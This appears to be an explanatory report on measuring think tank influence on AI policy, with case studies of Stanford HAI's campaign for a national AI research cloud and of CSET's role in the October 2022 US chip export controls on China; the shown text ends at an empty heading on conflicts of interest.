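# Think tank influence on AI policy: eleven case studies

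## How to tell whether research changed a policy

A think tank is an organisation outside government that produces research and proposals meant to inform policy. Broadly, the term includes university policy centres and nonprofit research groups as well as the large Washington institutes. Many think tanks now work on artificial intelligence (AI), and they, their funders and their critics often say that this work shaped what governments did. These claims are hard to check because laws don't list the people whose ideas went into them, and by the time a government acts, several groups have usually recommended the same action.

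A think tank's work can reach a decision by several routes. Richard Haass, then head of policy planning at the US State Department and previously a vice-president of the Brookings Institution, described most of them in the department's *The Role of Think Tanks in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2002). Think tanks publish books, articles and short briefs that a busy official might read. They host meetings where officials can try out an idea before committing to it, and their researchers testify at congressional hearings. They also supply staff to new US presidents, who have hundreds of mid-level and senior posts to fill. Ronald Reagan drew 150 people from three think tanks over two terms. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) points out that think tanks also write legislative proposals, and a legislator's overworked aide can copy a well-drafted paragraph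 word for word.

Kim and his co-authors traced citations through about two million US policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited outside reports that drew on scientific papers, they cited think tanks more than any other kind of source. But congressional committees favored left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and right-leaning ones under Republican control. A committee that picks sources to suit its majority may have made its decision first, in which case the research it cites didn't change that decision.

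No route guarantees a result. Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter* found that many policy professionals in government doubt the credibility of think tank research. Even putting people in office may not be enough. Peru kept its schools closed for two years during the Covid-19 pandemic, longer than any other country, and former directors of two of its leading think tanks served as education ministers for most of that time. The example comes from On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024), which lists half a dozen decisions that went against the advice of well-funded and well-connected institutes.

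### Whether, what and when

In everyday speech, research "influences" a decision if it changes whether the decision is made, its content, or its timing. The philosopher Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, drew much the same distinction for causes in general. He argued that a cause can determine when and how something happens without determining whether it happens. In his example, hanging caused the death of Ned Kelly, a nineteenth-century Australian outlaw, even though Kelly would have died eventually anyway, because it determined when and how he died.

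A claim that a think tank shaped a decision raises three questions: without the research, would policymakers have made the decision at all, would it have had the same content, and would it have come at the same time?

Research can affect a policy's form or timing even if the policy would have been adopted anyway. In 1992 two Washington think tanks, the Institute for International Economics and the Carnegie Endowment, proposed an "economic security council". The incoming Clinton administration then created a National Economic Council, and Haass, in the U.S. Department of State volume, presents this as a proposal put into practice. He may be right, but Bill Clinton had campaigned on the economy and might well have wanted such a body anyway. Even then, the proposal could still have helped to settle the council's form or to make it one of the new administration's first actions.

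An organisation's counterfactual influence is the difference between what a government decided and what it would have decided without the organisation's work. Suppose a rule had a 60% chance of adoption without a think tank's research, and the research raised that to 70%. The think tank's influence on whether the rule is adopted is ten percentage points, even if the final rule copies its report word for word.

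Suppose the same year could be run a hundred times. The rule passes regardless of the research in sixty runs, passes because of it in ten, and fails in thirty. (This assumes that the research never sinks a rule that would otherwise have passed.) If we know only that the rule passed, the chance that the research made the difference is ten in seventy, or one in seven. Copied wording helps answer a separate question, which is whether the research changed the rule's content. In the sixty runs where the government would have acted anyway, it might have written a weaker or stronger rule, or chosen a different figure, without the think tank. An organisation can therefore have a small effect on whether a rule exists and a large effect on what it contains. Research can also affect timing. If the same rule would otherwise have taken effect eighteen months later, the research added eighteen months of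 the rule being in force.

An action can also make an outcome more likely without causing it. Lewis imagines two terrorists who put unreliable bombs on two different flights. One bomb goes off, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb that failed had also made that headline more likely, but played no part in causing it. In the same way, a briefing can make a decision more likely even though something else ends up causing it.

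Analysts can't observe the 60%, so they have to estimate it from evidence such as what the government had already promised, who else was asking for the same rule, and how often similar campaigns succeed. It is easy to overlook that success rate when studying only victories. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared the campaign for US health care reform, which became law in 2010, with the campaign to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits. Both had serious money, research and allies behind them for years, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt wrote that the difference may have been mainly luck, and in their account most campaigns fail.

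An apparent failure can hide influence too. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) points out that a group that seems to have lost may have prevented an outcome it would have liked even less. It may also have shaped a proposal before its formal publication, and so had no reason to lobby while the legislature debated it.

### Why credit does not add up

The counterfactual influence of different think tanks on a policy need not add up to 100%. If a bill needs votes from both parties, one think tank might win over the necessary Republicans and another the necessary Democrats. The bill would have failed if either think tank had been absent, so each can truthfully claim the whole law, and their claims add up to 200%. In another case, two think tanks could send the same proposal to an official who would have acted on either submission. Each then has a counterfactual influence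 of zero, because the official would have made the rule without it, although there would have been no rule if neither had sent the proposal.

Both sums are correct. A counterfactual estimate describes what would happen if one organisation disappeared and everything else stayed the same, so the estimates for different organisations need not add up to 100%.

Theorists have tried to develop better measures. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2004) uses the example of an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets in by 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive. If it is 11–0, no single vote made a difference, though it would be strange to say that nobody elected the winner. The paper defines a vote's "degree of responsibility" as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that vote became decisive. Each winning voter therefore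 scores 1 at 6–5, where no other vote has to change, and 1/6 at 11–0, where five others would. Another measure, the Shapley value from game theory, is the average amount a party adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The parties' shares always add up to the whole.

| Measure of credit | Both groups necessary | Either group enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual influence | 100% each | 0% each |
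| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley value divides credit into shares that add up neatly. But it gives each group half in both situations, even though losing one group would have stopped the law from passing in one of them and changed nothing in the other. The top row is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what a government would have done without a particular think tank, although its figures don't add up as neatly.

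In many real cases, either of two causes would have been enough, but only one produced the outcome. In Lewis's example, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers would have obeyed either of them alone, but when both give orders they obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. A think tank that recommends in March what a minister told the department to prepare in February is in the sergeant's position. Its advice was sound, officials heard it, and the outcome matched it, but officials acted because of the minister's instruction.

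### Process tracing

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the think tank, so social scientists use process tracing to test causal explanations of a single case. They ask what evidence each competing explanation would have left, then look for it. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a simple timeline and sorts the evidence by whether an explanation must pass a given test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

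A "hoop test" is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. Collier illustrates it with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead. One suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, a stranger who had been lurking around the stables. Simpson fails the test because someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have chosen curry for that night's meal. Similarly, if a think tank says that its paper gave a ministry an idea, but the ministry's own draft contained the idea before anyone there had seen the paper, the claim is false. If the paper came first, the claim could be true, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

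A story can fail a "smoking-gun test" and still be true, but passing comes close to proof. Holmes finds that Straker was carrying a peculiar surgical knife, and concludes that Straker meant to lame the horse. Collier notes that the strength of this evidence depends on how odd the knife is. It is close to proof if nobody carries such a knife without a reason, but if the knife is merely unusual, it is what process tracers call a "straw in the wind", evidence that makes the story more likely without proving it. In policy, the equivalent might be an email in which an official pastes a think tank's paragraph into a draft regulation and asks colleagues to keep it. The email would nearly prove where the paragraph came from, but would not by itself show that the regulation depended on it.

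According to the evaluation guide BetterEvaluation, the ideal evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but evaluators rarely get it. They usually have to build a case from weaker evidence.

Rival explanations for a policy change can be true at the same time. When they can, *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) explains, confirming one does not test the other. For example, proof that a minister relied on a think tank's memo does not show that industry pressure had no effect. On Think Tanks lists the usual rival explanations: the decision-makers' own agendas, public opinion, private interests, policies spreading from one government to another, and luck.

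Process tracing has a bias too. Analysts who insist on seeing every link in the causal chain tend to miss influence that passed through private conversations, because undocumented influence looks the same as no influence. The common alternative, comparing what a group asked for with what it got, overstates influence, since people often get what they want for reasons unrelated to their asking. Dür recommends using both methods so that their biases counteract each other. This is sensible, but he concedes that it doesn't tell the analyst what to conclude when the two methods disagree.

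### Four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The order of dates is the easiest evidence to check, because reports and laws are dated, but it is also the weakest. Whether the recommendation came before the decision is a hoop test, and on a busy subject dozens of reports will pass it, most of which no official ever opened. Even a paper published a month after a decision could have influenced it, because think tanks circulate drafts and brief officials before they publish.

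A close match between a published recommendation and the words or numbers of a later law, rule or order is better evidence, and it is stronger the less likely the match would be without influence. Two documents on one subject will share stock phrases by chance, but a shared oddity, such as an unusual number, an idiosyncratic definition or a copied mistake, is much harder to explain that way. Even then, both texts may draw on a third, or the think tank may have learned what officials were planning and recommended it. Some groups may also get what they want without trying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities to study how far organisations that lobby little or not at all see their goals met. A match is mostly evidence about influence on what a decision says, and is poor evidence on whether the decision would have happened without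 the think tank.

Insider testimony can help show whether research changed a policy, because people involved in the decision may know what they would have done without it. But they may also misremember. Dür describes how interviewees read later knowledge back into earlier events and connect events that had little to do with each other, even when they have no reason to distort the truth. Testimony is more credible when it is specific, when several people give it independently, and especially when it goes against the speaker's interests.

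Documents obtained from government rank highest as evidence. Emails, successive drafts and meeting records, whether leaked or released under freedom-of-information laws, were usually written before anyone knew the outcome or who would want credit for it. Drafts can show the week in which a sentence was added to a rule and who sent it. But agencies redact documents and phone calls leave few records, so the absence of a document proves very little. The ranking is only a rule of thumb, because a frank interview with the official who drafted the rule can be more useful than a heavily redacted page.

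### Who gains from a claim of influence

Testimony needs this much care because almost everyone who gives it has a stake in the answer. Think tanks depend on grants, and funders like to see results. (The largest funder of AI safety policy research is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, the political scientist Abelson writes that directors describe their influence differently depending on who is asking. The head of one Canadian think tank told him that measuring its impact on policy was "virtually impossible". To donors, directors claim enormous influence and cite counts of media mentions, downloads and appearances before committees. Those counts measure how active an organisation has been, not whether it changed anyone's decision.

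Snider, in *Think Tanks’ Dirty Little Secret*, observes that think tank researchers feel as much pressure as academics to claim ideas but much less to acknowledge where they got them. A policy report has no section in which the author must say who proposed the same idea earlier. An idea that several groups have discussed for years can therefore easily reach the public as the discovery of the last one to publish it.

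Other people have reasons to play influence down. Officials like to say they reached their own conclusions, and an organisation may keep quiet about a success because, as Dür notes, visible power encourages opponents to organise against it. A flat denial from a ministry, or a modest answer from a think tank widely believed to be powerful, is therefore weak evidence that the research had no influence.

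Opponents can also gain by exaggerating a think tank's influence. A law looks worse if people believe a small private group with a rich backer wrote it, and that story may provoke a backlash. Think tanks and their detractors therefore spread the same stories of think tank power, as On Think Tanks also notes. When an organisation and its fiercest critic agree that it was behind a decision, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the story suits them both. Dür reports exaggeration on both sides in European trade policy, where campaigning groups and business lobbyists each complain that the other has the real influence.

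## Stanford's campaign for a national AI research computing resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared pool of computing power, data and AI models for US researchers whose universities can't afford their own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the country's university science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The plan began at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which called it a National Research Cloud. Congress took up the idea quickly but has been much slower to fund it.

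### From a letter to a law

HAI's co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, made their public case in March 2020. In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), they pointed out that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing on a single chatbot, Meena, which was more than academic researchers could afford. The cloud they proposed would give academics affordable time on powerful machines, large government datasets in a secure setting, and expert help with both. They first asked only for a task force from universities, government and industry to plan it.

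By then HAI had spent months collecting signatures from the presidents and provosts of 22 leading universities for a letter to the president and Congress. Accounts of when the letter went out conflict. Li and Etchemendy wrote in March that they were holding it back because of the pandemic, but a later HAI white paper dates its publication to that month. The universities had sent it by the end of June, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). A bill to create the task force was before Congress by then, with support from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google, and Mozilla. The Washington Times (2020) reported that IBM and Microsoft had also joined the call for a research cloud.

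Congress included the task force in the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 1 January 2021 when Congress overrode Donald Trump's veto. Trump had vetoed the act over legal protections for internet companies, as The Batch's *U.S. New Year's Resolutions for AI* explained. The task force was a tiny part of a huge bill, so few legislators can have based their votes on it.

The white paper *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) disclosed that Stanford had lobbied for the task force. Russell Wald, HAI's policy director and one of the paper's four authors, had built a coalition of universities, companies and civil society groups to push for it. HAI's deputy director, Michael Sellitto, said in Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the institute "can take some credit for the idea", and added that there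 was no funding yet.

### Two designs

The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) listed the task force's 12 members that June. Li was the only one from Stanford. Andrew Moore came from Google, and two others from universities with large supercomputing centres: Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas at Austin. NSF and the White House science office each supplied a co-chair.

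HAI's white paper appeared four months later, while the task force was still gathering evidence. It drew on six months of work with a class of Stanford students and on comments from government, industry and civil society. The paper recommended that a contractor run the cloud at first, as a federally funded research centre attached to an agency. The cloud would later become a public-private partnership governed by officials, academics and people from the technology industry. The paper advised against creating a new federal agency because the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of personal data between agencies.

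Faculty whose universities certify them to lead research projects would get access first, and students would get access through them. Everyone eligible would get a basic allowance of computing, and those who needed more could apply for it. The Stanford team left companies out because it doubted that the cloud's managers could identify which of the country's roughly 31 million small businesses were doing research.

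The biggest choice was whether to rent computing power or build it. Ho and colleagues compared renting from Amazon with the cost of Summit, a government supercomputer in Tennessee. Under constant use for five years, and with a 10% discount, renting similar hardware would cost 7.5 times as much. The government would need a discount of about 88% to break even (1 − 0.9/7.5). Even if demand rose and fell sharply, renting would cost 2.8 times as much. Ho and colleagues still recommended starting with rented time, because a new machine takes about two years to build and researchers already knew the commercial software. Meanwhile, the government would test public machines on a small scale, then decide whether to rely on those or on rented ones.

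The task force delivered its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It agreed with HAI that the resource was needed but differed on several details.

| | HAI, 2021 | Task force, 2023 | In place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A research centre under contract to an agency, later a public-private partnership | NSF, with a steering committee and a separate operating organisation | NSF, with an operations centre led from San Diego |
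| Who gets access | Faculty, and students through them | Researchers and students, including those at small firms with federal grants | Researchers, educators and students |
| Rent or build | Rent first, and test public machines | A mix of new and existing resources, mostly owned by third parties | A mix of federal, university and company resources |

HAI lost the argument about companies. Stanford HAI (2022) had welcomed most of the task force's interim recommendations but opposed commercial access at launch.

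Both plans for dividing up computing time resemble XSEDE, an older NSF programme that allocated time on university supercomputers. XSEDE decided small "startup" requests within about two weeks and sent larger ones to a committee that met every quarter. According to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023), the task force also wanted peer review to handle small "startup" projects separately from large ones. HAI had studied XSEDE and cited it in support of its own two-level scheme. This similarity is therefore poor evidence that the task force copied HAI, since both could have copied NSF.

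### The subsidy objection

In October 2021 AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to recommend against shared computing altogether. They argued that nobody outside the big technology companies could build a large enough research cloud any time soon, because those companies owned the software and tools as well as the machines. In their view, the government would have to license all this from the companies, so public money would strengthen the firms whose dominance the cloud was meant to offset and make them harder to regulate.

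The critics quoted Etchemendy, who had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. The two groups wanted the money to go instead to scholarships, neglected fields of research and public oversight of AI.

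They had reason to be suspicious. HAI's white paper disclosed that the institute received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of those companies had backed the campaign.

*Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, a reply in The Hill by the people who wrote the white paper, argued that power over AI research was already concentrated in a few companies and would become more so without a public cloud. It described renting computing time as a short-term measure while the government built its own machines, and said many universities had found owning machines far cheaper than renting. The white paper had conceded that the cloud would not break up the industry's power, and that even a public supercomputer needs chips from a concentrated industry.

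The cost figures count in HAI's favour, since an institute writing to please its cloud sponsors would be unlikely to publish an estimate that their product costs 7.5 times as much as the public alternative. But the reply to the critics depends on the government building its own machines in the second stage, and HAI had proposed only a pilot of that. The critics would be right if Congress paid for the rented time and never funded the government's machines.

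Neither side foresaw that the companies would donate. Time reported that Nvidia promised $30 million worth of cloud computing and related support when the pilot began. Donated computing is closer to what the free-market critics wanted, which was for companies to simply give credits to academics, and it is not a subsidy to the donor in the sense Whittaker meant. The worry about dependence still applies, though, because researchers who learn on a donor's system may stay with it, and the donor can stop giving. Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still arguing against the programme in April 2024, in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

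### A pilot without the billions

The task force had asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion was for computing and other resources, according to MeriTalk's *AI Task Force Asks Congress for $2.6B to Stand Up R&D Hub*. Congress did not provide the money. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led NSF to start a pilot with ten other agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits, using what the partners could contribute.

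The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had supported the programme the previous summer, and by September 2026 NSF was making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas centre that Stanzione heads, won a five-year, $35 million NSF award for an operations centre. According to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

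The operations centre is roughly the operating organisation that the task force had in mind, so their budgets can be compared. After $2.25 billion for resources, the task force's total leaves about $350 million, or $58 million a year, for operations and evaluation. NSF's award is $7 million a year, about an eighth of that. NSF's announcement lists the centre's duties as coordination, training, user support and running a website through which researchers reach the resources, and does not include buying computers. NSF has other money for hardware, including a separate $100 million programme of regional AI computing hubs announced in August 2026, but nothing on the scale of the 2023 plan.

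The CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR permanently in law, has moved slowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the current House version in March 2025. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Four senators reintroduced their version in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). If both chambers pass the bill, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

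HAI got its task force within a year of publicly asking for one, but almost six years later the cloud it described still lacks a budget to match. A task force costs little and commits nobody to its conclusions, while a $2.6 billion request has to compete with everything else in the science budget. The unanimous committee vote shows that hardly anyone in Congress objects to NAIRR, but legislators can still put other programmes first when they divide up the money.

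### Who else wanted it

The most serious rival explanation for the 2021 law is the influence of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It sent Congress a recommendation for a national AI research infrastructure around 1 April 2020, days after Li and Etchemendy's post. Its commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and Congress was already expecting its advice. The commission may have picked up the idea from HAI, which had been canvassing universities since the previous year. The dates are consistent with that but don't prove it.

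NSF's earlier work is a rival explanation for what came later. The agency had funded university supercomputers for decades, and since 2018 it had been developing CloudBank, a program that gives researchers time on commercial clouds. With this experience, NSF could have set up something like NAIRR without a new law.

The other universities and the cloud companies are harder to treat as rival influences, because HAI recruited many of them. A letter from Stanford alone would have looked like one rich university asking for favours, so the other signatures may have been essential. The companies had their own lobbyists and a commercial reason to support the bill whoever proposed it, but there is little sign that they were pressing for a research cloud before HAI asked.

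### The three questions

The federal government would probably have created some programme of AI computing for academics without HAI, given the commission's recommendation, NSF's existing schemes and the rush of interest in AI after ChatGPT. But without HAI, the 2021 defence act would more likely than not have lacked the task force provision. HAI asked for that specific body, found allies and sent a lobbyist to Congress, and the law created a body with the mix of members HAI had requested.

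HAI had a good deal of influence on the broad idea of NAIRR. The definition in the U.S. Code combines computing power with government datasets, as Li and Etchemendy had proposed, whereas earlier NSF schemes had mostly offered computing alone. HAI had much less effect on how the programme works. NSF runs it, university supercomputing centres coordinate it, and companies contribute to it. This arrangement looks more like an extension of NSF's older programmes than like the white paper's proposal.

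HAI probably brought the task force forward by about a year, since the next annual defence act was the obvious place for the commission's proposal. That year may have mattered, because the task force needed 19 months to report and finished in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the executive order that led to the pilot. Had it started a year later, Biden would have signed the order before the plan was finished, and NSF might have spent 2024 designing a pilot instead of running one.

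## The October 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department published export controls that cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. Several of the people behind the controls had worked at a university think tank before they took jobs in the White House and helped make the policy themselves, whereas Stanford's institute campaigned for its research cloud mostly from outside government.

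### What the rule did

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The October rule required a licence to sell China high-performance AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips, and officials were to refuse most applications. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they lived abroad and worked for a foreign company.

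Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would have missed much of the trade. The Commerce Department therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC's factories use American machines and software, so the controls applied to chips made there too.

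Nvidia had learned about part of the rule on 26 August, when the government privately told the company that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China or Russia. This account comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former officials about President Biden's China policy. News of the restriction came out on 1 September and caused confusion until the full rule appeared, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips for games and consumer electronics.

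### What the researchers had proposed

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with a founding grant from Open Philanthropy. The foundation gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, and staff members Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all later joined the Biden administration.

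Chhabra co-wrote CSET's *Agile Alliances*, a February 2020 paper that listed ten things the United States could do about AI with its allies. One was to "exploit hardware chokepoints", the steps in chipmaking that only a few companies can perform. The United States would work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and with Japan to restrict sales of other chipmaking equipment. This was meant to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies owned all the factories mass-producing the best of those chips, would then agree on the terms for selling them to China.

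Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse export licences by default for the most important chipmaking equipment, including any photolithography machine able to make transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. Equipment makes up as much as 80% of the cost of a chip factory. Companies in the three countries had more than 90% of the market for it, and Chinese companies had about 2%. The paper estimated that with these controls, China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6% as its existing machines wore out. Adjusted for the quality of the chips, its share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

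Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to keep selling chips to China "for peaceful commercial purposes" and refuse only the military and the surveillance apparatus. They worried that a wider ban would push Chinese buyers toward Chinese factories and encourage those factories to grow. If China kept buying abroad, the democracies would also keep their power to cut off particular buyers. A later CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, repeated the goal of keeping China dependent on foreign chips.

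Buchanan wrote more about why computing power mattered than about how to restrict it. Buchanan (2019) told the Senate banking committee that governments' attempts to control the export of computer code were usually futile, and called attention to computing power instead. *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020) described AI as the product of computing power, algorithms and data. The paper, published in August 2020, gave officials a framework for policy but didn't contain a draft of the rule.

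In March 2021, Congress's National Security Commission on AI published a 750-page report that recommended export controls on China and set a goal of staying at least two generations ahead in advanced chips. Matheny was a commissioner, so the commission's agreement with CSET is not independent support for CSET's ideas.

Other think tanks were interested in the same equipment. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, published in 2019 or 2020, called it perhaps the best opportunity for slowing a competitor's AI. In 2020, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) advised Washington to seek agreement with other chipmaking countries rather than impose controls alone.

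| | Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse most licences, together with Japan and the Netherlands | Refuse most licences for advanced production, with the United States going first |
| Advanced AI chips | Sell to peaceful commercial buyers | Refuse most licences, even for commercial buyers |
| Chips made in Taiwan or South Korea | Coordinate with those governments | Apply US law through the foreign direct product rule |
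| Intended result | China keeps importing its best chips | China can neither import nor make them |

The rule matches CSET's papers fairly closely on equipment, but on chips it does nearly the opposite, aiming to stop the sales to China that the papers recommended continuing. CSET's published research therefore does not readily explain the whole policy.

### How the chips came into the plan

The change happened inside the White House in 2021. The Wire China, a news magazine, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a September 2025 article. It reported that the incoming team had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and that both cutting off AI chips and using the foreign direct product rule to do it were a "critical extension" of that plan.

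The work centred on a new technology directorate at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Chhabra ran it, and Khan joined, as did Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had led research at the AI commission and had never worked at CSET. Matheny held a senior post split between the NSC and the White House science office, and brought in Buchanan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, McGuire and Chhabra worked with the NSC's economics staff to find the chokepoints and the legal powers to use them.

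By the summer of 2021 the directorate had settled on an approach, and a committee of cabinet-level officials approved it. A plan for the first controls was ready late that year. These dates fit a report in The Wire China that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. He meant the foreign direct product rule, which Washington used against Russia two months later. So the chips were very likely part of the plan by the summer and almost certainly by December. Neither account identifies the person who first suggested adding them.

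The reason for adding them is clearer. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues, some of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared a month after Khan and Flynn's paper, then seemed to confirm this. Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that these two results were enough to convince him and others who would join the administration.

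If computing power decides who leads in AI, an equipment ban alone is slow, because China would go on importing the best chips while its factories aged. A two-generation lead isn't safe either, because a developer can make up for older chips by using more of them. McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that government analysts still assumed in 2024 that China could combine chips in this way without any drawback. Sullivan dropped the commission's goal in a speech on 16 September 2022, saying that being "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

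The Treasury disagreed. Janet Yellen, its secretary, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Their officials expected China to catch up anyway, and thought a chip ban would only encourage it to build its own industry. Khan and Flynn had made a similar argument in 2020, but Khan was now working for the side that favoured the ban. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, also leaned towards the Treasury's view. The Pentagon and the departments of State and Energy sided with the NSC.

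CSET's research had shown how hard it would be for China to build its own chipmaking equipment. The NSC could therefore argue that Chinese factories might gain customers from a ban on foreign chips but still be unable to buy the machines to serve them. Biden backed the NSC and had signed off on the controls by early 2022.

Much of this history comes from people who made the policy and are proud of it, so its reliability is open to question. The Carnegie Endowment warns that its interviewees may have indulged in "self-aggrandizements", and thanks Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire for their help. But some of the testimony comes from people with less to gain. Treasury officials, who lost the argument, describe the same division inside the administration, and Gregory Allen of CSIS, a competing think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions.

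### Other causes

The Trump administration had already used most of the tools. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to cut off its supply of American components. *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) called this a clumsy approach to a complex supply chain, because even chips designed by American companies are often made elsewhere. Suppliers could argue that goods shipped from other countries weren't US exports. In 2020 the Commerce Department responded with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and the administration pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines.

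CSET was following events as well as leading them. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision as a "commendable start" to their approach. McGuire told The Wire China that researchers had found the chokepoint while the Trump administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". But the measures against Huawei and SMIC applied to named companies, while the 2022 rule covered AI chips for a whole country. That was a big step further, and the Huawei case did not make it inevitable.

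Sullivan might have taken that step even with different advisers. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said that the administration was convinced before ChatGPT that computing power was central to AI. He had created the technology directorate and staffed it with people who held that view. Outsiders cannot tell whether he already agreed with them when he hired them or whether they persuaded him afterwards. Buchanan's account suggests that they persuaded him. He recalled that Sullivan and other senior staff "heard us out" when few people cared about AI, and that Sullivan gave the team "a lot of rope".

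Biden himself told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly. He thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Given these views, he would probably have approved some new restriction, though we can't infer which one from them.

The Pentagon had its own reason to act, which didn't depend on any theory about AI. Chinese weapons designers were reportedly using supercomputers to develop hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. In its official justification for the rule, the US government also said that China was using supercomputers to modernise its armed forces. But those reports alone support a narrower measure, such as blacklisting particular supercomputer centres, rather than stopping a Chinese internet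 company from buying an A100 chip.

The crisis over Taiwan affected the timing of the controls. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island on 2 August 2022, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around it and sending almost two hundred aircraft into its air defence zone. The letter to Nvidia went out 24 days after Pelosi's arrival. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls weren't a direct response, but that China's exercises had made the need to act quickly clearer.

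Officials had other reasons to hurry. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could stock up. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were moving slowly. Taiwan may well explain why the policy came out that autumn rather than the following winter, but it can't explain why the policy existed, because Biden had signed off months before the visit.

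### The charge of a conflict of interest

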